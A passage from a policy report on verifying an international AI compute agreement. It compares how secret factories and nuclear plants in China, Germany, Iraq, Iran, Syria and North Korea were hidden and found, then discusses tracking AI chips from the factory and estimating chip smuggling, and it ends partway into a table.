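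The detection lag was therefore at most about three and a half years, and perhaps less, since analysts had already reported on the province's industrial growth in February 1972. They could not work out the plant's purpose, however, and called it the "Shih-yen-chen Unidentified Industrial Complex", although the same report labels several factories in Wuhan as motor vehicle plants. The truck plant may have been hard to recognize because it was split into separate parts, or because no finished trucks were standing outside yet.

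The Jinkouhe plant in Sichuan, which enriched uranium for weapons, shows a different failure, because analysts knew about the plant but misjudged when it would start operating. They had a photograph from August 1968 that showed construction well under way. In 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected the plant to be fully operational by late 1974, and a 1974 national estimate moved the date to 1975. Chinese histories say it began operating in 1970. Arms Control Wonk's *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant* attributes the error to the weather. The plant lies in a gorge that is usually full of cloud, and attempts to photograph it in 1969, 1970 and 1971 produced no good images.

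None of the American reports described here mentions 816, but none of them covers Fuling either, and several are partly redacted. American analysts may have seen the tunneling, missed it, or taken it for something else, so 816 is not a proven intelligence failure.

These cases suggest that the United States was fairly good at noticing large new buildings, worse at identifying their purpose, and worst at telling when they began operating. The campaign as a whole stayed secret longer than many of its factories did. The phrase "Third Front construction" first appeared in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, in January 1978. Naughton came across the term in a university library in Wuhan in 1982, eighteen years after the campaign began, and started copying every reference onto index cards. Just over a hundred cards gave him enough material for the first serious published study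 of the program. He could do this only because the ban on mentioning the campaign had ended.

### The price of dispersal

Transport was the most obvious burden. To reach its new factories, China built more than 8,000 kilometers of railway in the west, through terrain that required thousands of bridges and tunnels. Meyskens estimates that about 5.5 million people worked on the railways, most of them from rural militias. On the line from Chengdu to Kunming alone, 2,100 workers died. Builders had to redo many stretches of it because of design errors, and when China later modernized the line, it abandoned about a quarter of the original route.

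Concealment made this worse. Planners often kept main rail lines at a distance from factories, so each site needed extra roads and track. Dongfeng's truck plant and the Panzhihua steelworks both needed them. More than half of the major lines were not running until after 1973. If the war that China feared in 1969 had broken out, much of the Third Front would have had no good way to move its products.

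Naughton reports that many of the factories produced nothing and that many others made only tiny batches, more or less assembled by hand. Naughton's *The Third Front* (1988) mentions a bearing factory in Gansu where the local water turned out to be contaminated, so trucks had to bring in drinking water for years.

Many plants left the mountains once the state allowed it. *三线建设初期的工厂筹建* describes the founding of a military electronics plant that opened in rural Hubei in 1972. The plant later moved to the city of Xiangyang and went bankrupt in 2005. *Ordinary Life within an Extraordinary Project* follows workers whose factories moved from the valleys of Guizhou to the edge of the provincial capital in the early 1990s.

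It is hard to say how much of the money was lost. The Chinese economist whose article prompted Naughton's research put the waste at 100 billion yuan, about half of the official total. Some historians judge the program more favorably. Chris Bramall found that it raised living standards in Sichuan, and Meyskens stresses that western China's share of the national railway network rose from 19 to 35 percent. But the program's main purpose was to survive a war that never came, so no one can say whether the factories would have survived one.

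### Germany under the bombs

Germany's experience in the Second World War comes closer to a real test. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large government team, reported on it in 1945.

In early 1944 Allied bombers concentrated on German aircraft factories, and the Germans responded by splitting the big plants into hundreds of small ones in villages, forests and tunnels. The German air force still accepted nearly 40,000 aircraft that year, compared with fewer than 16,000 in 1942. The Survey also could find no measurable effect on essential arms production from the raids on ball-bearing factories, because Germany used up stocks, redesigned equipment and dispersed the machines. Germany had entered the war with a good deal of spare capacity, which made all of this easier.

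Synthetic oil production was harder to disperse because each plant was a single large system of pipes and pressure vessels that could not be moved into small buildings. After Allied bombers turned to these plants in May 1944, monthly output fell from 316,000 tons to 17,000 in September. A late program to build small and underground replacements achieved little before the war ended.

Dispersal also left German industry dependent on its railways, since parts that had once moved within a single factory now had to be shipped across the country. After months of attacks on the rail network, weekly freight car loadings fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945, and small factories that bombers had never found ran out of parts and coal.

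Production could move underground quickly if the tunnels already existed. After the British bombed the rocket center at Peenemünde in August 1943, Germany moved V-2 missile production into an underground fuel depot near Nordhausen, and the first missiles came out around the end of the year. The SS supplied the labor from concentration camps. About 60,000 prisoners passed through the Mittelbau-Dora camps, and some 20,000 of them died.

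### Does the comparison carry over to compute?

China and Germany dispersed their industry to survive attack. If bombers find one of seven equal sites, the owner loses a seventh of its capacity and carries on, but inspectors who find one of seven undeclared sites have proved a violation.

Suppose a verifier has a 50 percent chance of finding one large undeclared data center. If the state splits it into seven, and the verifier has an independent chance *p* of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁷. The state gains from the split only if *p* is below about 9 percent. If *p* is 20 percent, the verifier has about a 79 percent chance of finding at least one site, and if *p* is 3 percent, about a 19 percent chance. Dispersal therefore helps a violator only if small sites are much harder to find than large ones. They may well be, since a warehouse that draws 6 megawatts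 is far less conspicuous than one that draws 40. But the chances of finding each site are unlikely to be independent, because one contractor or talkative engineer may know about several.

The Third Front suggests that expense alone might not stop a state from hiding its compute. China put nearly two-fifths of its construction budget into remote sites for sixteen years, when it was poor and had just come through a famine. A hidden cluster of 29,000 H100s would be a far smaller burden, even though it would cost about a billion dollars and splitting it among distant sites might waste a sixth of its work. But Mao's colleagues were reluctant to fund the Third Front until they believed that war was close. A verifier will therefore learn more by asking how threatened the inspected state feels than whether a secret site makes economic sense.

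The analogy is weakest when it comes to physical needs. A truck plant takes in steel and coal every day and sends out trucks, so it needs a railway and a town full of workers. A data center takes in electricity and data, and its equipment arrives once. A typical server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 29,000 chips come to roughly 470 tonnes, or a few dozen truckloads. Perhaps a hundred people could run the site. Most of what made the Third Front costly and visible from above would be absent, leaving the power supply, the cooling and the fiber connection.

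Speed differs just as much. The Second Auto Works took about six years to produce trucks. xAI had the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus cluster running in an old appliance factory in Memphis about four months after work began. Detection that came three years late was tolerable for a truck plant but would be useless for a data center that needs four months to build and 100 days to train a model. This speed also suggests that a state in a hurry would hesitate to dig a new cavern. If the work took even a third as long as it did at 816, the chips it planned to install would be out of date before they ran.

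I think the history applies rather well to chip factories. An advanced chip factory has more in common with Germany's synthetic oil plants than with its airframe workshops, because it is one tightly connected process that needs steady power, very pure water, scarce machines and constant visits from suppliers. During the Third Front, China tried to build a military electronics base in the valleys of Guizhou. Naughton says that the base ran into "immense obstacles", and that some of its firms set up offices in Shenzhen as soon as the city opened as a special economic zone. Many later moved to the suburbs of Guiyang, and substantial operations went to Shenzhen. A state could probably build a secret data center in a remote valley without much trouble, but a secret chip factory would face most of the Third Front's problems.

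American analysts in the 1970s waited years for a clear photograph of Jinkouhe, but private researchers can now buy satellite images whenever they like. Secrecy has also worked outside Mao's China. The United States built a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia, and kept it secret for about three decades, until the Washington Post exposed it in 1992.

### China's new hinterland policy

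The Third Front appears to have had a successor since July 2024, when the Communist Party's Central Committee resolved to develop a "national strategic hinterland" and build backups for key industries. The State Council had already described Sichuan, the heart of the Third Front, as a strategic hinterland for the country's development. The motive is similar, in that China would want inland plants that could keep working if war or a blockade cut off the coast.

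A separate policy has been moving data centers inland too. The Eastern Data, Western Computing program, which the government launched in February 2022, has eight national computing hubs. Four are in the inland provinces and regions of Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, and a fifth covers Chengdu and Chongqing. The official reasons are cheap land, plentiful electricity and, in several of these places, a cool climate. Cheap land and plentiful electricity have also drawn American companies to West Texas.

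These facts do not show that China is hiding AI infrastructure in a second Third Front. The government published both policies and named the hubs, and provinces compete to attract tenants. Putting a data center underground is also weak evidence of concealment, since the Chinese internet company Tencent publicizes the servers it has put in tunnels in a Guizhou hillside. No agreement is in force that would require China to declare these data centers, so none of them can count as undeclared.

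If an agreement came into force, open backup capacity inland would comply with it as long as the state reported the chips. The published hubs would give a verifier a list of places to start, but they would also be good places to hide a cluster, since one more large building with a heavy power line would not stand out. Because declared and hidden capacity could both be inland, a verifier would look for mismatches, such as more chips at a hub than the state had reported, or an unlisted site that drew power like a data center.

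## How secret nuclear plants were found

The secret nuclear plants that Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea built from the 1980s onward show better than the unfinished Project 816 how well a state can hide such a plant. Outsiders eventually learned of them, and inspectors, defectors and captured documents have since revealed much of their history. There were also two serious false alarms, one of which helped to start a war.

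### Why a centrifuge plant is easy to hide

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for bombs. The usual machine for this is the gas centrifuge, a tall, narrow cylinder that spins uranium gas very fast. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, leaving the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. Because the gain from one centrifuge is so small, operators pipe many together in a cascade.

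The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear programs, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb. A few thousand simple centrifuges can make that much in a year. They fit in a hall the size of a supermarket, draw little power and give off almost nothing. Davis and Kay, who both inspected Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, judged in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that even 1,000 centrifuges would be fairly easy to conceal.

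### Six discoveries

Six cases are documented well enough for a rough estimate of the detection lag. Most of the dates are accurate to within about a year, but those for Kangson are less certain.

| Site | Work began | Discovery | Detection lag | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment program | 1982 | Mid-1991 | 9 years | A defector, then inspectors who photographed the equipment |
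| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2001 | August 2002 | 1 to 2 years | An Iranian exile group, then satellite images and inspectors |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2002 | Noticed in 2006, identified in early 2009 | 4 years to notice, 7 to identify | Satellite images, an anti-aircraft battery, spying |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | About 2001 | Noticed about 2005, identified in 2007 | 4 years to notice, 6 to identify | Photographs from inside the building |
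| Yongbyon enrichment hall, North Korea | April 2009, by North Korea's account | November 2010 | 19 months | North Korea showed it to American visitors |
| Suspected enrichment plant near Kangson, North Korea | About 2002 | Made public in 2018 | Up to 16 years | American intelligence that reached the press, and satellite images |

At al-Kibar, Syria hid a reactor inside a plain square building in a desert valley and built it without a cooling tower. American analysts noticed the building but could not tell what it was until Israel obtained photographs of the interior. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007. Syria's purchases had also left a trail, but it became useful only after the bombing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that Syria's atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding.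 Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers gave its use as acid filtration. Syria stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

The hall at Yongbyon was inside an existing building at North Korea's best-known nuclear complex, which satellites photographed constantly. Nobody outside the country is known to have identified it before North Korea chose to reveal it. American officials thought the country probably had other secret enrichment plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons*. In 2015 the State Department wrote of a "clear likelihood" of further unreported sites (Kim 2015, *U.S. believes North Korea has secret nuclear facilities*). Kangson may be one of them. Some specialists doubted that it enriched uranium, but in September 2024 North Korea published photographs of a centrifuge hall that analysts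 matched to the building there.

The IAEA's routine inspections led to none of these six discoveries. Most of its agreements were designed to check the nuclear material that states declared, and Baker finds that the agency depends on tips from national intelligence services to learn of suspicious sites elsewhere. Its inspectors did discover on their own, in 1992, that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. They worked this out from measurements at declared facilities, which did not show where the undeclared plutonium was.

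### Iraq's magnets

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started. Iraq then turned from reactors to uranium enrichment, and in 1982 its physicists began working on electromagnetic separation at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research center. In electromagnetic separation, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq’s Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, a machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them past a powerful magnet, which deflects the two isotopes differently, so that they land in separate collectors.

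IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha throughout these years to account for the fuel of two research reactors. Iraq's agreement with the agency covered only declared nuclear material. The IAEA could call for a special inspection, but Davis and Kay point out that it had never used that power anywhere and that no government had asked it to do so in Iraq. Meanwhile, the Iraqis built several generations of separators close to the reactors.

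Iraq was also working on both centrifuges and electromagnetic separation to enrich uranium, but most experts expected only centrifuges. The United States had used electromagnetic separation for its first uranium bomb and then abandoned it as inefficient, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Iraq started from unclassified American data on this older method and improved the machines with microprocessors and fiber optics. Export controls did not cover any of the equipment. Iraq ordered the iron cores for its magnets from a European foundry in a rough shape that did not reveal their purpose, then finished them at home.

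Iraq's nuclear program employed an estimated 27,000 people and cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. Its main production plant was at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad. The plant had its own 175-megawatt substation, but no air defenses or rings of fences, because the army had closed off the surrounding area. During the 1991 war, the Americans thought the plant might make centrifuges or missiles. A plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets into the largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. The Americans concluded that the site was important and destroyed it from the air, along with an identical complex at Ash Sharqat in the north, still without knowing what the buildings were for.

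They learned the answer because Iraq had lost the war and had to admit inspectors with far broader rights. In May, the first team saw that Tarmiya could not have been a centrifuge or missile plant. During its visit, an Iraqi fled the country and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic project. Meanwhile, Iraqi crews were burying, digging up and moving large metal disks.

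On June 28 inspectors arrived unannounced at a military transport compound near Fallujah. Guards refused to let them search it but allowed a few to climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove 30 kilometers around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq then admitted that it had been enriching uranium.

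Eight of the planned 70 separators were running at Tarmiya when the war began. At full output, the plant would have made enough material for one or two bombs a year. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough for its first bomb. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* reports that as late as November 1990, American intelligence expected no Iraqi weapon until the late 1990s. President George W. Bush set up the commission after American intelligence later made the opposite mistake and overestimated Iraq's weapons programs.

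Nobody knows how long the program would have stayed secret without the war. The nine years in the table therefore depend on wartime conditions, which a verifier would not want and could not create.

### A mountain near Qom

The discovery of Fordow is usually described as an intelligence success. Once inspectors were regularly visiting Natanz, Iran could no longer make bomb material there undetected. Western intelligence services reasoned that Iran would want a second plant and spent several years looking for one, according to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009).

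In 2006 the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to a mountain near the city of Qom. TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* reports that the agency took this as a clear sign of something important but considered several explanations, and some analysts suspected a decoy. Satellite images also showed tunneling, an intelligence official said in Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site*. American, British and French agencies pooled their intelligence, including material reportedly taken from Iranian computers, and by early 2009 they had high confidence that the site was nuclear.

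The three governments did not tell the IAEA about the tunnel right away. An official at the White House briefing explained that a tunnel at an early stage could have many uses, and that they wanted to wait until it was undeniably an enrichment plant. They had to hurry because Iran found out that they knew. On September 21, 2009, Iran sent the IAEA a vague letter about a new pilot plant. The three governments briefed the agency on September 24 and went public the next day.

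Inspectors entered the plant in late October. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) records room for sixteen cascades with about 3,000 centrifuges. Much of the piping was in place, but Iran had not yet brought in any centrifuges. The design matched what the intelligence services had described. A plant of that size is too small to fuel power reactors but could enrich enough uranium for a bomb or two a year.

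Iran said it had started building in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images of construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Brannan, an outside analyst writing at the time, dated the start of the enrichment plant to between January 2006 and June 2007 in *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, and thought the older tunnel entrances were probably unrelated. If that dating is right, the CIA noticed the plant almost as soon as construction began.

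In 2018 Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents. In *Summary of Report*, Albright, Pabian and Stricker matched a photograph from the archive to the support buildings at Fordow and concluded that construction had begun as early as 2002 as part of a nuclear weapons program. The estimated time between the start of construction and first suspicion therefore rose from less than a year to about four years, a correction that came nine years after the plant's history had seemed settled.

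According to the documents, such a small plant could be useful because its designers meant to feed it uranium that Iran's civilian agency had already enriched to about 3 percent. This would roughly triple its yearly output of bomb material, since the open program would have done much of the enrichment. A secret AI project could similarly avoid much of the computing by starting from a published or stolen model.

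The date of a secret plant's discovery can differ by years depending on whose discovery is counted. The CIA noticed Fordow in 2006, identified it in 2009 and shared its findings only when it had to. A verifier that relies on a friendly government's intelligence may learn of a plant long after that government does.

### An empty tunnel in North Korea

American suspicions about Kumchang-ri, a village in the hills northwest of Yongbyon, were reasonable. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* says that satellite photographs showed tunnels and pipelines there in 1989, and that the military crew that had built the Yongbyon complex was working there. The volume of excavated soil suggested space for a reactor, and nearby dams could have supplied cooling water. In October 1998, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni*, a South Korean opposition politician claimed that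 North Korea would soon make enough plutonium for eight to ten bombs a year.

North Korea had promised in 1994 to freeze its plutonium program in exchange for fuel oil and other benefits, and a secret reactor would have broken that promise. Members of Congress threatened to cut off funding for the oil. Four rounds of talks about access followed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* reports that North Korea asked for $300 million. The United States refused to pay for a visit but agreed to a project to improve potato growing.

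In May 1999 a team of fourteen Americans spent three days at the site. They measured every underground area of the main complex and walked through the tunnels several times by routes they chose. According to the State Department's statement, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy as *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and nothing indicated that anyone had ever installed equipment. The department concluded that the layout was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly suited to a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, though major changes could make it usable. A second team found the tunnels still empty a year later, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

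The cost of the visit depends on whether the food aid counts as payment. NTI says that North Korea received 600,000 tons of food afterward, worth about $300 million, the sum it had first demanded. American officials insisted that the aid was humanitarian and unrelated to the inspection. North Korea was in a famine and the United States had pledged 500,000 tons the year before, so much of the food would probably have come anyway.

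The political damage is easier to see. An American official later told the U.S. Senate that two events in 1998 had called the whole policy toward North Korea into question, naming first the protracted negotiations of that summer. The Acronym Institute reported that North Korea's news agency mocked the congressmen who had raised the alarm over what it called "nothing but an empty tunnel". While American officials worried about the tunnel, North Korea was acquiring centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

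Still, this false alarm ended about as well as one can. The inspectors got in, the agreement survived, and North Korea could hardly have faked the evidence, since a bare rock tunnel of the wrong shape for a reactor could not have held one a month earlier.

### Aluminum tubes

The other false alarm ended much worse. In early 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges. Nuclear specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. The specialists had good evidence, because Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 about a conventional rocket whose tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material.

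In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with moderate confidence, in a joint estimate, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. UN inspections resumed in late November. According to the United Nations, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council on March 7, 2003, that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived program in three months of intrusive inspections. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

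Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that it had ended its nuclear program in 1991. They thought the tubes had been for rockets. Iraq had raised suspicion by demanding far more precision than rockets seemed to need. The investigators found that engineers had tightened the specifications partly because they feared their superiors and wanted to appear to be fixing the rockets' poor accuracy.

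The WMD Commission traces the mistake partly to 1991, when analysts were surprised to learn that they had missed a huge Iraqi program. They were determined not to miss another, and over time they went from reasonably suspecting that Iraq had forbidden weapons to presuming it did unless proven otherwise. But the way they read the evidence made such proof impossible. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, some analysts called this a cover story, and when they found little evidence of a program, they took it as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding it.

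In 1992 Davis and Kay had already worried that Iraq had a secret centrifuge plant that inspectors had not found, because the centrifuges it had handed over did not match the sophistication of the materials it admitted importing. Their inference was sensible, but Iraq had bought parts far faster than it could use them. It had obtained enough aluminum for 2,500 centrifuge housings and enough magnet cores for 10,000 motors, but had built only four centrifuges by 1990. The investigators found that its centrifuge work had essentially ended in 1991.

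About 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis died in the Iraq War and the violence that followed. Not all of this harm can be blamed on the intelligence error, because the nuclear claim was only one of the arguments for the invasion, and some American leaders wanted to invade for other reasons.

### The sites nobody found

The table includes only secret sites that have been found, so it makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose states started ten secret plants ten years ago. Outsiders found five of them, after one, two, four, six and seven years, and the other five are still hidden. The average lag among the known cases is four years. But the hidden plants have already gone undetected for ten years, so the average for all ten will be at least seven. Statisticians call this a selection problem, and studying the known cases more carefully cannot remove it.

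Other errors make detection look slower than it was. The public lag for Kangson may be much longer than the true one, because intelligence agencies knew about the site before newspapers did. The Yongbyon case is hardly a measure of detection, because North Korea itself revealed the hall.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few successful nuclear weapons programs remain unknown. States want such weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, so they usually announce them, and a new government may reveal what an old one hid. South Africa's president revealed its program in 1993, after the country had dismantled its bombs. The first reason applies less well to AI, because a state could benefit from a secret model without telling anyone that it had one, for instance by using it to break into computer networks.

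The true detection rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many sites were never found. The closest substitute is Baker's review of the record. Under the IAEA's basic agreements, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities that the agency did not notice. Baker finds no known major failure under the stronger agreements introduced after Iraq's program was discovered. Iran is the only state known to have pursued weapons under those agreements, and inspectors there found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared locations. A system that catches only a quarter of violators would still have a 25 percent chance of catching the first one, so one success in one case is compatible with almost any detection rate. The IAEA's goal of a 90 percent chance of detection applies to the theft of the most sensitive material from declared plants, not to the discovery of secret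 ones.

### What carries over to AI

Detection at the nuclear pace would be far too slow for AI. The six sites in the table stayed secret for a combined 41 years or so before outsiders identified them, or roughly one chance in seven of discovery per year. A secret data center could be built and used to train a model in about seven months. At the nuclear rate, the chance of finding it in that time would be about 9 percent. The true chance would be lower, because the table includes only sites that were found.

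A verifier of compute has a large advantage because a data center draws far more power than a centrifuge hall. But Tarmiya's substation could have supplied four of the 38-megawatt clusters described earlier in this report, and analysts who had seen the site still guessed wrong about the plant because they didn't know what to look for. Iraq had chosen a method that was widely considered obsolete, because it could get the equipment without attracting attention. A state that cannot buy the newest AI chips might likewise use many older ones, and a verifier who knows only what a modern AI data center looks like might not recognize the result.

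Nuclear inspectors can also look for traces of a kind that AI chips do not leave. Particles of enriched uranium stay on walls and in dust for years. Iran renovated the Kalaye Electric workshop before it let inspectors take samples in 2003, but they still found enriched uranium there. If a state trucked its servers out of a warehouse, an inspector who arrived a week later would find cables, cooling equipment and an oversized power supply. These would be suspicious but would not prove that the building had held AI chips. For the same reason, a false alarm about AI chips would be harder to resolve than the one at Kumchang-ri.

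The most important difference may be that AI chips have ordinary civilian uses. Some of Iraq's centrifuge equipment had fittings that were useful only for centrifuges, which proved its purpose. A rack of AI chips is the same whether it serves a hospital or a forbidden training run. If a verifier had to prove the purpose of every suspicious data center, most cases would resemble the dispute over the aluminum tubes.

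An agreement can avoid much of this difficulty by making it a violation to leave a large cluster undeclared, whatever the cluster does. The intelligence services waited years on Fordow because they wanted proof that it was an enrichment plant. The IAEA's rules required Iran to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one, though Iran had announced in March 2007 that it no longer considered itself bound by this requirement. A similar rule for compute would require states to declare any data center above a certain size before construction starts. The verifier would then only have to show that the building was an undeclared data center. Some failures to report would be honest mistakes, especially by private companies, so the agreement would need a way to correct them without a crisis.

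The essay *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) advises people who work on AI verification to avoid worst-case thinking. Iraq in 2002 strongly supports that advice, but in 1990 the worst case was closer to the truth than the official estimate. A verifier cannot know in advance which situation it is in, but it can decide before an inspection what findings would clear a site and tell the inspected state. There was such a test at Kumchang-ri, because a reactor needs a cavern of a certain size and shape. For a suspected data center, the test might be whether the building has enough power and cooling to run a significant cluster. A building that fell well short would be cleared, even if nobody explained what it was for.

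## Counting AI chips from the factory onward

A building with enough power and cooling for a significant cluster is harmless until someone fills it with AI chips, which few companies can make. A verifier might therefore do better to track the chips from the factory than to search a whole country for suspicious buildings.

### The case for following chips first

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips partly because small data centers are hard to find. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and roughly 500 data centers already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Special cooling equipment might distinguish such a site from other data centers, but some H100s need only air cooling, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise the difference.

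They also point out that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. In 2024, more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to work other than AI. Inspectors who visited every large site would have spent most of their time in buildings with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. AI's share has grown since, which weakens this argument. Finally, they argue that the supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 factories needed to make AI chips.

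There are good objections to counting chips this way. Tracking that starts now misses chips already sold. A state with its own chip factories might omit some of their output from the count. The count also doesn't show where missing chips are. Finally, it requires a definition of an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart borrow the one in American export controls, which officials have already had to rewrite once, and worry that a state might one day link up large numbers of gaming chips instead.

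Scher and Thiergart accept much of this and recommend watching both chips and data centers, but they expect chips to be the more reliable target. That seems right for chips not yet made, but the verifier will need the other search methods much more for the millions already in use.

### What can be counted at each stage

Several companies handle an AI chip before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs its chips but does not own the factories that make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC prints the circuits on silicon disks called wafers and cuts each wafer into dies, the small rectangles that do the computing. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory, which comes in stacks. A packaging plant joins dies and memory into a finished chip. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro then build servers, usually with eight chips each, and sell them directly or through distributors.

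The 29,000 H100s needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days would look like this along the way:

| Stage | What a verifier can count | Amount for 29,000 H100s | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Orders, and the speed of each model | One design | Nothing physical to count |
| Fabrication | Wafers and working dies | About 660 wafers | Outsiders can't easily check how many dies work |
| Memory | Memory stacks | 145,000 stacks | Other kinds of chip use the same memory |
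| Packaging | Finished chips with serial numbers | 29,000 chips | Covers only declared plants |
| Servers | Complete machines | About 3,600 servers | People can move or copy labels |
| Buyers | Invoices and customs records | About $1 billion | The buyer on paper may not be the user |

The figure of 660 wafers is based on 63 dies fitting on each wafer and 70 percent of them working. A factory that processes 50,000 wafers a month would get through 660 in less than half a day, so a count of wafers has to be very accurate to be useful. The share of working dies is a bigger problem. If a factory produces 1.5 million dies a year and reports that 70 percent work when 72 percent do, 30,000 working chips go unreported.

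Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty. A large reprocessing plant can separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, ten times what the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Chips are easier in one respect, because after packaging they are separate objects that inspectors can count one by one. Packaging is therefore probably the best place to start an exact count. Inspectors could check that count against deliveries of memory. Each H100 needs five memory stacks, so if the memory companies delivered enough for 1.1 million chips and the packaging plant reported 1 million, inspectors would need an explanation for the other 500,000 stacks.

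An accurate count of chips can still list the wrong buyer. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC knew how many chips it had made but apparently not who they were for. The country of sale is an equally poor guide to who is behind a purchase. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that both companies have Chinese owners.

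Companies that wanted certainty used to have employees watch a production run and follow every sealed crate to its destination. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls this practice expensive and prone to abuse. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, recommends a cheaper approach in which the US government would require a notice whenever anyone exports, re-exports or changes the ownership of a controlled chip. These notices would extend the record beyond the first sale, where most records now end.

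### The chip ledger

A chip ledger brings these counts together:

missing = produced − located − destroyed

Nvidia has already done something like this for one customer, the Singaporean company Megaspeed. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of them. None were reported destroyed, so about 50,000 were missing, in the sense that the auditor had not seen them. That does not prove that anyone smuggled them, and Nvidia later said that it had found substantially all of the rest in other warehouses.

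A global ledger would need to be extremely precise. The world had roughly 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, judging by figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A cluster of 29,000 H100e is 0.13 percent of that. If the auditors got either total wrong by 1 percent, the error would be as large as seven such clusters. A ledger for China alone is more manageable, because China had about 2 million H100e and the same cluster would be 1.5 percent of them.

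The count is least reliable for chips sold before the agreement. Nobody had to record where they went after the first sale, and many have changed hands since. Owners who bought smuggled chips have a reason not to report them. Other owners have thrown out broken chips without keeping proof, so the verifier would struggle to tell whether a claim to have scrapped 5,000 chips was true. The verifier can require serial numbers, cameras and regular counts for new chips, but these measures can't show what happened to older chips before the agreement.

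This gap stops growing once new production is under control, and old chips gradually fail. But better algorithms let their owners do more with the ones that still work. If algorithms improve sixfold in a year, five-sixths of the missing chips would have to fail in that year just to keep the danger constant, and chips last much longer than that.

### How many chips have gone missing already

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have found ways around the rules. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, made two separate estimates of how many chips they smuggled.

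One estimate starts with chips that leave legal channels. The researchers collected allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. They reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. Then they increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody detected. They assumed that journalists and officials detect about a quarter of it, but considered rates from 10 to 80 percent. (A note to the report gives the upper end as 60 percent.)

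The estimate of total smuggling depends almost entirely on what share of it the known cases are assumed to represent. Suppose that 150,000 H100e from those cases did reach China. The total is about 190,000 if they are 80 percent of all smuggling, 600,000 if they are 25 percent, and 1.5 million if they are 10 percent. The 25 percent figure rests partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

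The other estimate starts with the black market inside China. Reporters had found dozens of sellers there, so the researchers multiplied a plausible number of sellers by a plausible volume for each. For 2024 they used between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

| Estimate | Middle value (H100e) | 90 percent range (H100e) |
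|---|---|---|
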